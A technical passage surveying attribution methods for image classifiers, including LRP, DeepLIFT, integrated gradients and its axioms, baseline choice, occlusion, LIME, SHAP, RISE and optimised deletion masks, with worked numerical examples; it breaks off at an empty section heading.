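Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and a relevance of 1. The products of inputs and weights are 2 and −1, which sum to 1. If ε is negligible, the first input receives 2/1 × 1 = 2 and the second receives −1/1 × 1 = −1. The shares add up to 1, as conservation requires. The first input's share is larger than the neuron's relevance because it offsets the second input's negative share.

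A larger ε breaks conservation. With ε = 0.01, the shares are about 1.98 and −0.99, so 1% of the relevance is lost. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to images of tissue and sets ε to 1 in the last layer. In the neuron above, that would give shares of 1 and −0.5, and half of the relevance would be lost.

The epsilon rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the second input were 1.99 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.01 and the shares would be 200 and −199. These shares then become the relevances that the rule divides in the next layer down, so a few such neurons can dominate the map. The tissue study therefore follows a common recipe. It uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer and another rule, the alpha-beta rule, in the convolutional layers. The alpha-beta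 rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

R_i = Σⱼ [ α · z⁺_ij / z⁺_j − β · z⁻_ij / z⁻_j ] · R_j, with α − β = 1

Here z⁺_j is the sum of the positive products and z⁻_j the sum of the negative ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two inputs get 2 and −1, whether the second input is 1 or 1.99. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 1 and 0, and the negative evidence disappears. The rule keeps the shares bounded, but the user decides in advance, by choosing α and β, how much negative evidence the map shows.

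The rules also differ in how they treat biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. If the bias counts as part of z_j, it takes a share of the relevance that never reaches a pixel. In the saturation example, the ReLU outputs 0 at x = 2, so all of the output of 1 comes from the bias. The epsilon rule therefore gives the input a relevance of 0, and the gradient there is also 0. Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that avoid saturation, but its basic form does not avoid it in their example.

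### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, does solve the example. It runs the network twice, once on the picture and once on a reference picture, and explains the difference between the two scores. At each neuron it divides the relevance in proportion to how much each input's contribution changed. Written with a bar for the values from the reference, its basic rule is

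R_i = Σⱼ [ (z_ij − z̄_ij) / (z_j − z̄_j) ] · R_j

as Ancona and colleagues present it. The biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel.

In the saturation example, the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1 at the reference x = 0. At x = 2, it receives −1 and outputs 0. Its input fell by 2 and its output fell by 1, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of 0.5 instead of the gradient, which is 0. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the overall slope is also 0.5. Multiplying that slope by the change of 2 in x gives x a share of 1, the full difference in the output.

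This method requires two forward passes and one backward pass. The step from the reference to the picture is large enough to span the flat region, but the method does not evaluate the model at any point in between.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients does look in between. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the baseline x′ to the picture x, average the gradient along it, and multiply the average by how far each pixel moved:

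IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a black baseline, the pictures along the line are the original photograph at increasing brightness. At the dark end, the score has not yet flattened out, so the gradients there can still show which pixels affect it.

In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5, and the share is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

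A computer approximates the integral with m evenly spaced pictures:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1, …, m

In the saturation example, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The exact shares must add up to F(x) − F(x′), so if the sum of the computed shares isn't close to this difference, the user needs more steps.

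The pixels' shares add up to the total change in the score because of the chain rule. As α increases, the score changes at a rate found by multiplying each pixel's gradient by the distance that pixel moves, then summing over all the pixels. Adding up this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, and each pixel's share is its part of that total. A user can therefore add shares together to find how much a group of inputs contributed. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of a network's score and all other pairs −3%.

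They also applied the method to GoogLeNet and judged by eye that the resulting maps showed the objects' distinctive features better than maps made by multiplying the gradient by the image. In a picture of a fireboat, the gradient-times-image map highlighted irrelevant parts.

The same integral can be split among the neurons of a hidden layer. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) used this to find the neurons responsible for one region of a map. In a picture of two traffic lights, they ranked the neurons of a convolutional layer by how much they contributed to the shares around one light, then switched off the top 1%. The map moved to the other light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. When they switched off the top 1% by contribution to the whole picture, the confidence fell to 0.939 and the shares scattered. This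 is only one picture, but it shows that a region of the map can correspond to particular neurons whose removal has the expected effect.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust experiments to show whether their attribution method was correct, so they argued for it from axioms, which are properties that any such method should have.

Sensitivity requires that if the picture and the baseline differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a nonzero share. The saturation example shows that plain gradients violate it. Guided backpropagation violates it too. In the network

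f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

with x₁ = 3, the output falls from 2 to 1 as x₂ rises from 0 to 1. But the signal that reaches x₂ on the backward pass is negative, and guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, so x₂ gets 0.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions, however their layers are arranged. The function f above is identical to

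g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both subtract 1 from x₁ when it is at least 1, and output 0 when it is below 1. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the shares of x₁ and x₂ are as follows.

| Method | Shares in f | Shares in g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, biases take no share | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
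| LRP, biases take a share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

Both functions output 1. DeepLIFT divides the 1 differently depending on where the network subtracts its constant, because the chain rule holds for gradients but not always for slopes over large steps. LRP can avoid this dependence by giving the bias a share, but then the pixels' shares add up to 2 instead of 1.

The argument for this axiom is that a large network can represent the same function with many different sets of weights, and the random start of training may determine which set it ends up with. An explanation shouldn't depend on that accident. This is convincing if the aim is to explain what function the network computes. Someone who wants to know how the network computes it might reasonably prefer a method that can tell f from g, which the axiom rules out.

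Linearity requires that if a score is a weighted sum of two networks' scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. This rules out any method that takes absolute values. The scores x and −x add up to 0, so their maps should too, but their absolute gradients add up to 2. Linearity also rules out the final ReLU in Grad-CAM, for the same reason.

Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference in score from the baseline. Gradient maps don't satisfy it, and for most networks with biases, neither does the gradient times the input. In the example above, the gradient times the input gives 3 and −1, which misses the total by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues qualify this, because a method could satisfy completeness by giving the whole difference to a pixel that never changed. Integrated gradients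 can't do this, because the factor x_i − x′_i is 0 for an unchanged pixel.

Even for integrated gradients, completeness needs a condition that the original paper missed. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that a network with ReLUs or max pooling has no gradient at some points, and that the whole path may consist of such points. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient where x₁ = x₂, which holds everywhere on the line from a black baseline to a picture in which those two pixels are equal. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose slope is bounded, provided that the gradient exists almost everywhere on the path.

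The shares can also jump near such points. For max(x₁, x₂) and a black baseline, the first pixel gets the whole score in the picture (1, 0.99), and the second gets it all in (0.99, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the shares may be this sensitive to the picture when a network has ReLUs or max pooling, but not if the network's gradient changes only gradually.

### The uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed in their 2017 paper that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all the axioms. They first considered path methods, which work like integrated gradients but may follow a curve from the baseline to the picture. They claimed that only these methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and dummy, an axiom that gives a share of 0 to any pixel the function ignores. They then argued that the straight line used by integrated gradients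 is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable pixels with equal values get equal shares.

Both steps turned out to be wrong as stated. The second fails because symmetry is a weak requirement. Lerma and Lucas note that it applies only to pixels that have equal values in the picture and equal values in the baseline. A path must keep such pixels equal all the way, but it can bend in any way when pixels differ. They construct such a curve, though they call it artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

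The first step was to borrow a theorem from economics about sharing a project's cost among its participants. In that setting, higher demands never lower the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the theorem doesn't carry over to networks, whose scores can rise or fall. One consequence is that the axioms also permit paths on which a pixel's value overshoots and comes back.

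Such paths can give absurd results. For example, with F = x₁x₂, a black baseline and the picture (0.5, 1), a path could first raise x₁ to 1, then raise x₂ to 1, and finally lower x₁ to 0.5. The second pixel then gets a share of 1 and the first gets −0.5. The shares add up to the score of 0.5, but the first pixel's share is negative even though brightening a pixel never lowers the score.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving pixels from the baseline towards the picture can never lower the score, no pixel may get a negative share. With this axiom, the permitted methods are exactly the averages over monotone paths, on which no pixel turns back. This family is still large and includes the Shapley value, which averages over all the orders in which the pixels could switch from the baseline to the picture one at a time.

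*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. One set allows only a single monotone path and requires both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that the shares don't depend on the units, for example on whether a pixel runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. If a picture and its baseline differ in every pixel, changing each pixel's units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the picture into all ones. All the pixels then have equal values, so symmetry applies to all of them and the path must be straight.

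Another route adds symmetric monotonicity to completeness, linearity and dummy, without referring to paths. Symmetric monotonicity means that if the score responds at least as strongly to one pixel as to another everywhere between the baseline and the picture, the first pixel must get at least as large a share per unit of change. These four axioms are enough for smooth functions, but networks with ReLUs require either non-decreasing positivity as well or a slightly adapted version of symmetric monotonicity.

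A third approach specifies how to divide the score for simple products of pixel values. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ in proportion to the exponents, so the first pixel gets 100/101 of the score. The Shapley value gives each pixel half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but it is defensible because the product is 0 if either pixel is black.

They also doubt that a single best method exists, and suggest using the axioms to decide where integrated gradients is the right choice. This conclusion is more modest than the 2017 paper's and better supported. Their theorems don't address how well a map identifies the features a network relies on, and later theorems limit what anyone can infer from complete and linear methods.

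### The choice of baseline

Every share in integrated gradients contains the factor x_i − x′_i, so black pixels always get zero when the baseline is black. The black ball also vanished when the gradient was multiplied by the pixel values. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, whose black pixels would get zero. With a white baseline, those pixels could get a share, but white pixels would always get zero.

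The baseline also affects the shares of the pixels that remain visible. For the three-pixel model from the beginning, with the score 4x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ + 0.5, the picture (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) gives these shares.

| Baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| White (1) | −3.6 | −0.1 | 1.4 | −2.3 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

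Switching from the black baseline to the white one reverses every sign. The picture scores 0.7 more than a black image and 2.3 less than a white one, and each row correctly divides its own difference among the pixels. But a reader who isn't told the baseline can't know which comparison the red and blue pixels refer to.

The choice of baseline affects how far one can trust the published examples. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. With a black baseline, the edges of the lesions got positive shares and the interiors got negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion. They may be right, but another baseline could have changed the signs, so the conclusion needs support from at least one more baseline.

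"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline image that scores close to zero, so that the pixels' shares can be read as parts of the class score. The baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, traces of the microscope would appear in the map of an elephant. A black image contains no signal for object recognition. Random noise doesn't either, but black may give cleaner edges.

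Ancona and colleagues call the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary. It is reasonable because a network with no biases, and with activation functions that map 0 to 0, outputs exactly 0 for an all-zero input. Even with biases, the output is often close to 0. Some colour has to stand for "missing" because an ordinary network can't process a picture with a pixel missing, but that colour can also occur as a real part of a picture.

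Lundstrom and colleagues list several attempts to get around this. A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, averages the maps from a black and a white baseline. In the three-pixel model, the average matches the mid-grey row of the table, so the blind spot moves from black to mid-grey. In a deep network, the gradients along the two paths differ, so a grey pixel will usually keep some share. But if the gradients have the same sign, the pixel's two contributions still have opposite signs and at least partly cancel.

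Erion and colleagues (2021) object that solid black or solid white images are unlike anything in the training data. They use training images as baselines instead and average over many of them. Completeness then means that the shares add up to the picture's score minus the average score of the baselines. The map explains why this picture scores higher than a typical one, which is often what people want to know. The map also depends on the training set, so adding a thousand bird pictures would change the map of a blackbird even if the network stayed the same.

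A blurred copy of the picture can also serve as the baseline. It avoids introducing a foreign colour, but blurring hardly changes an area of uniform colour, so x_i − x′_i is close to 0 there. The middle of the blackbird's wing would still get almost nothing, and the map would emphasise edges and fine texture. Sturmfels and colleagues compared blurred baselines with several kinds of random noise in 2020. Each of these baselines still relies on an assumption about what "nothing there" looks like, and comparing maps from two or three of them is an easy way to find out how much the assumption matters.

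### Other paths

Even with a fixed baseline, the shares depend on the path. Lerma and Lucas show this with F = x₁x₂. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first pixel's share is the area under the path and the second pixel's share is the area above it. A straight line gives each pixel half. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives the first pixel 1/3 and the second 2/3. A path that raises the first pixel fully before the second gives them 0 and 1. The shares sum to 1 every time, so checking for completeness can't reveal a poor choice of path.

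Methods usually leave the straight line to reduce noise. The half-bright pictures along it may be unlike any photograph, and gradients there can fluctuate wildly. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) attributes the problem to noise that accumulates along the path, and uses the network's own gradients to choose a different one. At each step, it changes the pixels to which the score is currently least sensitive. The paper proves that this path preserves symmetry, which makes it a practical counterexample to the uniqueness claim, whereas Lerma and Lucas's curve was artificial. However, the method is not linear. Two networks generally lead to two different paths, and their sum to a third, so the map for the summed network generally does not equal the sum of the two networks' maps.

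Xu and colleagues (2020) start from a heavily blurred picture and gradually remove the blur. This avoids introducing information from a separate baseline, and the pictures along the path are plausible, if blurry. Sarpong and Commey also mention paths defined by a generative model, a network that produces images. These paths can stay closer to realistic pictures, but the map then depends on the generative model as well as the classifier.

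Combining integrated gradients with SmoothGrad also reduces the noise, but with 50 noisy copies and 100 steps, one map takes 5,000 gradients.

### Where the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues found that these methods often produce similar maps even though they look quite different, and worked out why. LRP with the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT both amount to an ordinary backward pass with a different slope at each activation function, multiplied by the input and by its difference from the baseline, respectively. If an activation function f receives z for the input and z̄ for the baseline, the slopes are as follows.

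| Method | Slope at each activation function | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x |
| LRP, epsilon rule | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x′ |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the gradient, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. The epsilon rule is therefore the same as gradient times input in any network whose only activation functions are ReLUs, as long as ε is negligible and the biases are assigned their share of the score. If the network also has no biases, an all-zero baseline makes every z̄ equal to 0. DeepLIFT's slope then also becomes f(z)/z, so all three methods give the same map.

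Ancona and colleagues prove that integrated gradients gives the same attributions as the other methods for linear models. With a zero baseline, it also matches them on ReLU networks without biases. In such a network, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles every value in every layer, including the score. The gradient therefore stays the same along the whole line from black to the picture, so its average along that line equals the gradient at the picture itself.

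The saturation that integrated gradients corrects with a black baseline comes from the biases. Without its two biases, the opening example becomes −ReLU(−x), which is 0 for every positive x. The score would then never rise above the baseline's, and a gradient of 0 would be correct. Real networks nearly always have biases, so the maps differ in practice. Agreement between two of these maps is weak evidence that either is right, because the methods may be computing almost the same thing.

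Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) define the family even more broadly in their survey of the theory, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They express integrated gradients, gradient times input and Grad-CAM as an average gradient times the difference from a baseline. In this form, the methods differ only in the baseline and the range over which the gradient is averaged. Grad-CAM fits this description if feature maps replace the pixels.

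With activation functions other than the ReLU, the methods can give very different results. The sigmoid function, common in older networks, outputs 0.5 for an input of 0. At z = 0.01, the slope f(z)/z is therefore about 50, while the true gradient is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule produced no meaningful maps on such networks because a few inputs received most of the relevance.

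In tests by Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT was usually a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients, but it fails when a network multiplies two of its own values. Their example is the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), with a zero baseline and the input (3, 2). The output is 2 × 2 = 4, but DeepLIFT's rules, in their formulation, give each input a share of 4, for a total of 8. Convolutional networks for image classification rarely multiply values in this way, but the attention in a vision transformer does so in every layer and needs its own relevance rules.

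## 2013 to 2019: maps from hiding parts of the image

Backward rules such as DeepLIFT's depend on which operations the network contains. Other methods avoid this by hiding parts of the image and running the model again. Most need only the model's outputs, so they work for any classifier, even one that a company offers only as an online service.

### Occlusion

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded a classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether it recognised the object or relied on its surroundings. If x_P is the picture with patch P covered, the importance of the patch is the fall in the output:

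a(P) = f(x) − f(x_P)

In these methods, f is usually the probability of the class rather than its score, so f can also fall because another class's score has risen.

In a photograph of a pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel affected the prediction most, so a feature can respond strongly and still have little effect on the class.

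The map also depends on the size of the hidden patch. In an example from The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition*, blacking out one cell of a three-by-three grid lowered a network's confidence from 95% to 67%. Smaller cells give a finer map, but hiding one of a hundred cells may hardly change the prediction. Hiding regions one at a time also misses any dependence between them.

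### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hid several regions at once. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), approximates the classifier around one picture by a linear model:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw a random mask z with a 1 for each superpixel that stays visible and a 0 for each one that turns grey.
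3. Run the classifier on the masked picture and record the probability f(z).
4. Repeat this N times, then find the weights w that minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)², where π(z) is larger for masked pictures that are closer to the original.
5. Colour each superpixel according to its weight.

The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first choose a limited number of superpixels, ten in their image example, using a regression that sets small weights to zero. Every zᵢ is 1 in the original picture, so a superpixel's sensitivity (its weight) equals its contribution (its weight times its value), unlike in the three-pixel example.

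LIME can only hide or show whole superpixels, so the segmentation limits what the map can show. If one superpixel contains both a dog's ear and part of the sofa behind it, the map can't separate them. LIME segments the image with an algorithm called Quick-Shift by default, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls this step crucial. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The linear model may also fit badly if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the picture, so they suggest showing the user the error of the fit, which gives some warning of this.

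LIME's approximation may also not be very local. In the image version that *GLIME* (2023) describes, every mask is equally likely, so each superpixel has an even chance of being visible. With 50 superpixels, a typical masked picture shows about 25 of them, and the chance of hiding five or fewer is about two in a billion. LIME therefore almost never samples the pictures close to the original that the weights π(z) favour.

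### Two regions with the same evidence

In the fire engine example, suppose a ladder and a siren provide much the same evidence. The probability of "fire engine" is 0 with both hidden, 0.8 with either one alone visible, and 0.9 with both visible.

Occlusion gives each of the two parts a score of 0.1, because hiding only one lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.8. A reader could easily conclude that neither part matters much, although the prediction disappears when both are hidden.

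The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For an image, the method reveals the regions one at a time, credits each with the rise in the output when it appears, and averages the credits over all possible orders. If the ladder comes first, it gets 0.8 and the siren gets 0.1. If the siren comes first, the credits are reversed. Each averages (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45, and together they account for the full 0.9.

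For n regions, with v(S) for the model's output when only the regions in the set S are visible, the Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. Occlusion uses a single term of this sum, as Sarpong and Commey point out, namely the one where S contains all the other regions.

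The occlusion value of 0.1 is the one to use for judging whether the classifier would cope with a photograph in which a tree blocks the ladder, and the Shapley value of 0.45 is the one to use for dividing the 0.9 between the regions. It is worth computing both, because the Shapley values alone don't reveal the overlap. If the ladder and the siren each added 0.45 independently, the Shapley values would be the same, but occlusion would give 0.45 instead of 0.1.

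LIME's scores depend on σ. If all four masks have equal weight, each region scores 0.45. If each hidden region divides a mask's weight by nine, the score is 0.17, and as the weighting narrows further, it approaches the 0.1 that occlusion gives. Ribeiro and colleagues let the user choose σ, so two correctly computed LIME maps of the same prediction can differ by a factor of four in this example.

### SHAP

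Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that LIME should use whatever weighting gives the Shapley values. They considered all methods that explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each visible feature, and proved that only the Shapley values have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the numbers add up to the prediction. This is completeness under another name.
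- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its number doesn't fall.

They called the resulting attributions SHAP values. To get them from LIME's regression, a mask that shows k of n regions needs the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from n. With four regions, the weight is 1/4 for masks that show one or three and 1/8 for masks that show two. Nearly empty pictures therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME favours the nearly complete ones. For the empty and the complete picture the weight is infinite, which forces the shares to add up exactly.

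An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of regions. Fifty superpixels have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, and evaluating them all at a thousand pictures per second would take more than 35,000 years. A simple approximation averages each region's contribution over randomly drawn orders. With 50 superpixels and 100 orders, this takes about 4,900 evaluations. Kernel SHAP instead fits the weighted regression to a sample of masks and estimates all the shares together. Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer evaluations for similar accuracy.

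*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also lists faster approximations for particular kinds of model. One of them, Deep SHAP, passes DeepLIFT's multipliers backwards through a network, with the average input as the reference. It is fast because it assumes that the input features are independent and the network is linear, but neither assumption holds for a network that classifies photographs.

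The uniqueness proof takes v(S) as given, but for images v(S) is the hardest part to determine. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the visible features, which requires knowing what the hidden pixels could plausibly have been. If the features are independent, one can replace the hidden pixels with values from other images, and if the model is also linear, with average values. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so different replacements can lead to different Shapley values, each unique for its own v.

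### RISE

LIME's maps can only be as fine as its superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used random masks without superpixels, and defined the importance of pixel u as the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

S(u) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 1 ]

Here M is a random mask and ⊙ multiplies the picture by it pixel by pixel, so hidden pixels become black. If each pixel is visible with probability p, the estimate from N masks is

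S(u) ≈ 1/(N · p) · Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(u)

The map is therefore a sum of masks, each weighted by the probability the classifier gave the class when that mask was applied to the image.

Hiding each pixel independently would cover the picture in speckles, and slight changes in pixel values can alter a network's output considerably. Petsiuk and colleagues instead sample a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, and cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position. The enlarged masks contain fractions, so the dimming varies gradually across the picture. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the estimate equals the average output when the pixel is visible, but only if one ignores this enlargement.

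In one test, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. The guess is plausible, but they did not check it by counting the black sheep in the data or retraining the network, the way the Grad-CAM researchers did with their classifier of doctors and nurses.

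Every RISE score includes the average output over all masks, so it is not a share of the prediction. In the fire engine example with p = 1/2, that average is (0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.625, which is also the score of a patch of sky that has no effect. The ladder scores (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85, and only the difference of 0.225 reflects its importance. Rescaling the map from 0 to 1 for display removes the common 0.625, but anyone who works with the raw numbers has to subtract it.

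### Masks found by optimisation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Their mask m has a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for each pixel u. If Φ(x; m) is the picture after the deletion, they minimise

λ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f(Φ(x; m))

The sum is the deleted area, f is the probability that remains, and λ sets how much probability must disappear to justify deleting one more pixel. They also describe a preservation version, which looks for the smallest region that is enough for the prediction:

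λ · Σ_u m(u) − f(Φ(x; m))

For the fire engine, let λ be 0.2 per region. The deletion objective is 0.4 if both the ladder and the siren are deleted, 1.0 if only one is, and 0.9 if neither is, so minimizing it gives a mask that covers both. The preservation objective is −0.6 if one region is kept, −0.5 if both are, and 0 if neither is, so minimizing it keeps just one. The choice of region is arbitrary, and a reader who sees only the ladder highlighted could wrongly infer that the siren was useless.

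Trying every mask is impossible, so Fong and Vedaldi use gradient descent to improve one mask step by step. Their method needs the model's gradients, unlike occlusion, LIME and RISE, though Fong and Vedaldi call it model-agnostic.

Without further constraints, the search tends to find masks that fool the network instead of removing the object. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added fine swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole. GoogLeNet failed on both altered pictures, but neither mask shows how the network recognises cups or poles in ordinary photographs.

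Fong and Vedaldi made such tricks harder in three ways. They optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarged it, shifted the picture randomly by a few pixels so that the mask couldn't rely on exact positions, and penalised differences between neighbouring mask values. The full objective is

λ₁ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · Σ_u |∇m(u)|^β + E_τ[ f(Φ(x_τ; m)) ]

where x_τ is the picture shifted by τ, ∇m measures how sharply the mask changes from one pixel to the next, and they set β to 3. To see the effect of the λ₂ term, compare a mask that deletes 100 scattered cells with one that deletes a single block of 10 by 10. The deleted area is the same, but the scattered cells have 400 edges and the block has 40, so the penalty is ten times larger for the scattered cells. These constraints also have a cost, since the method often failed to highlight very small objects.

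Anyone can test a mask of this kind by editing the picture. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each by hand, and blurring the spoon reduced the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar. In a photograph of a truck, another attribution method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

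They also used the masks to test a more general hypothesis than a single map could support. Across 3,558 pictures from 76 classes of animals, the masks deleted the eyes more strongly than the feet, on average, in every class.

The result still depends on how λ₁ and λ₂ balance area, smoothness and probability. A follow-up by Fong and colleagues, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), fixes the area in advance and allows only masks that are smooth enough. For each area, it finds the mask that keeps the output highest, then picks the smallest area at which the output reaches a chosen threshold. A mask with its area set to 10% of the picture is easier to interpret than one made with λ₁ = 10⁻⁴, though the user still has to choose the threshold.

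### What to put in place of the hidden part

All these methods compare a real photograph with a picture unlike anything in the training data. If covering a dog's face with a grey square lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the network may have lost evidence for a dog, or the square itself may have disturbed it. Let x* be the photograph that the camera would have taken if the hidden content had not been there. Then

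f(x) − f(x_P) = [ f(x) − f(x*) ] + [ f(x*) − f(x_P) ]

If f(x*) were 0.8, the dog's face would account for only 0.1 of the fall, and the grey square for the other 0.2. Nobody has x*, and many photographs could serve as x*, so the size of the error is unknown. The error can also have the opposite sign and make a region that matters look unimportant.

Filling the hidden part of an image with grey or black adds a patch whose sharp edges and shape can themselves count as evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may lead a classifier to predict "balloon". A grey square also can't show whether grey parts of the image matter, because covering them changes little. Baselines of one colour have the same problem. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports that one follow-up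 to Zeiler and Fergus used random pixel values. These avoid the problem with matching colours, but patches of noise are just as rare in photographs as grey squares.

Blurring a region avoids sharp edges, and Fong and Vedaldi found that it produced fewer artefacts than filling the region with a constant colour or noise. But it leaves areas of uniform colour almost unchanged, as a blurred baseline does. Petsiuk and colleagues also observe that a good classifier can often recover what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings and the coarse information that remains.

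A model of what images look like can fill in the hidden parts more naturally. Zintgraf and colleagues sample plausible pixel values for a patch given the rest of the picture, and average the classifier's output over the samples. Sarpong and Commey describe FIDO-CA, a method by Chang and colleagues that searches for a mask as Fong and Vedaldi do but uses a generative model to fill in the hidden parts. The completed pictures are closer to the training data, so the mask itself is less likely to cause the drop in the classifier's score.

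With a generated filling, the map instead measures what a region adds beyond what the rest of the picture already implies. If the left half of a dog's face is hidden, a good generator will paint another left half. The probability of "dog" barely changes, so the region scores close to zero, although the classifier may have used it heavily. Sarpong and Commey make the same distinction for Shapley values. Filling gaps independently of the visible part and filling them to match it give the same results only if the features are independent.

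| Filling | Assumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or black | A plain colour carries no evidence | Its edges and shape can count as evidence |
| Blur | The classifier needs fine detail | Colour and coarse shape remain |
| Generated | The generator knows what could plausibly be there | It can restore the evidence it was supposed to remove |

None of these is right for every purpose. A generator that paints plain background over a hospital's watermark gives the cleanest test of whether a classifier relies on the watermark. A generator trained on the same hospital's images could paint the watermark back in.

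Comparing several fillings is a useful check. Fong and Vedaldi optimised their masks with blur, simplified them, and applied them to 5,000 pictures with blur, a constant colour and noise. The probability fell quickly with all three, which is good evidence that the masks didn't just exploit a peculiarity of blurring. But all three fillings are unnatural, so they could still cause the same error, which a realistic filling would expose.

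### Cost and repeatability

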